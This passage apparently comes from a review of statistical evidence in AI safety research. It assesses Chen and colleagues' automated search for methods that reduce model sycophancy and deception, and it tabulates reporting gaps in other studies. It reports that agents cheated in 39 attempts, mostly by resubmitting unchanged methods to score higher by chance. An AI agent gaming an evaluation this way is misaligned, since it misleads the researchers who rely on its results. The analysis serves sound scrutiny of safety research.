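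Each figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts, which makes it too high, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The benchmarks averaged about 200 questions. Suppose the original model fails half the questions on each of three benchmarks, and 150 methods all truly close 16% of the gap. The best method would then appear, by chance, to close about 26%, the figure reported for sycophancy. For a result as large as the one for deception, chance would add only about seven percentage points. Real methods differ in quality, so the actual bias is probably smaller.

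Some of the agents tried to exploit this randomness. The researchers found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, and in 26 of those the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to score higher by chance. One agent described this as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". None of the cheating attempts became a reported result.

The best evidence comes from tests that played no part in the search. For each problem, the researchers kept one benchmark hidden from the agents. The method with the highest search score beat the original model on the hidden benchmark for all ten problems. If the methods had no effect there, the chance of improvement on all ten would be about one in 1,000. The researchers then used the hidden benchmarks to choose among the leading methods, and tested the chosen ones in automated conversations that hadn't influenced any choice. The chosen methods did better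 than the original models for almost every problem and conversation length. The gains on the hidden benchmarks also appeared in larger models.

The claim that the methods preserved the models' general abilities is weaker. The researchers rejected a method only if its 95% interval on an ability test fell entirely below the original model's interval. On IFEval, which tests instruction following, rejection required a drop of roughly 11 to 13 points. IFEval scores fell for all ten problems, and for five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. A standard test of the difference would detect a drop of about 8 to 9 points with the same data, so those five drops are statistically significant by that test. The ten comparisons aren't fully independent because they involve only five original models, but the methods probably made some models worse at following instructions.

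The study also provides little evidence about rare failures. The researchers used only benchmarks on which the original model scored below 90%, to leave enough room for improvement. Even if a model answered all 200 questions correctly, its true failure rate could still be as high as 1.5%. Chen and colleagues list rare failures as a problem for future work, and suggest that better estimates of rare risks could give automated researchers something to optimize.

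### What the reports disclosed

"Not given" means that the figure is missing from the main account of the result.

| Result | Unit | Prompts | Samples per prompt | Judge error | 95% interval for the reduction | Held-out test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clearer instruction, UK AI Security Institute | Run | Not given | Not given; about 500 runs per wording | Not given | Calculated: 86% to 99% | None |
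| Falsified data, Apollo Research | Run | One environment | 100 for Sol, 10,000 for Astra | Not given | Calculated: 99.2% to 99.7% | Counts for one of six environments |
| Serious flags in coding, OpenAI | Task | 54,218 | One per model | Not given | Calculated: 30% to 69% | Past staff tasks, not chosen for difficulty |
| Clinicians' ratings, OpenAI | Response | Not given; 507 to 677 responses per subject | Not given | Experts agreed 71% to 77% of the time | Not given, and not calculable | Estimates from live traffic |
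| Ethical dilemmas, Kutasov and colleagues | Run | Three kinds of situation | Not given | Not given | Error bars without counts | Automated audits |
| Ten problems, Chen and colleagues | Mostly one answer | About 200 per benchmark | Not given | Researchers inspected about 25 responses per benchmark | Not given | Hidden benchmarks and automated audits |
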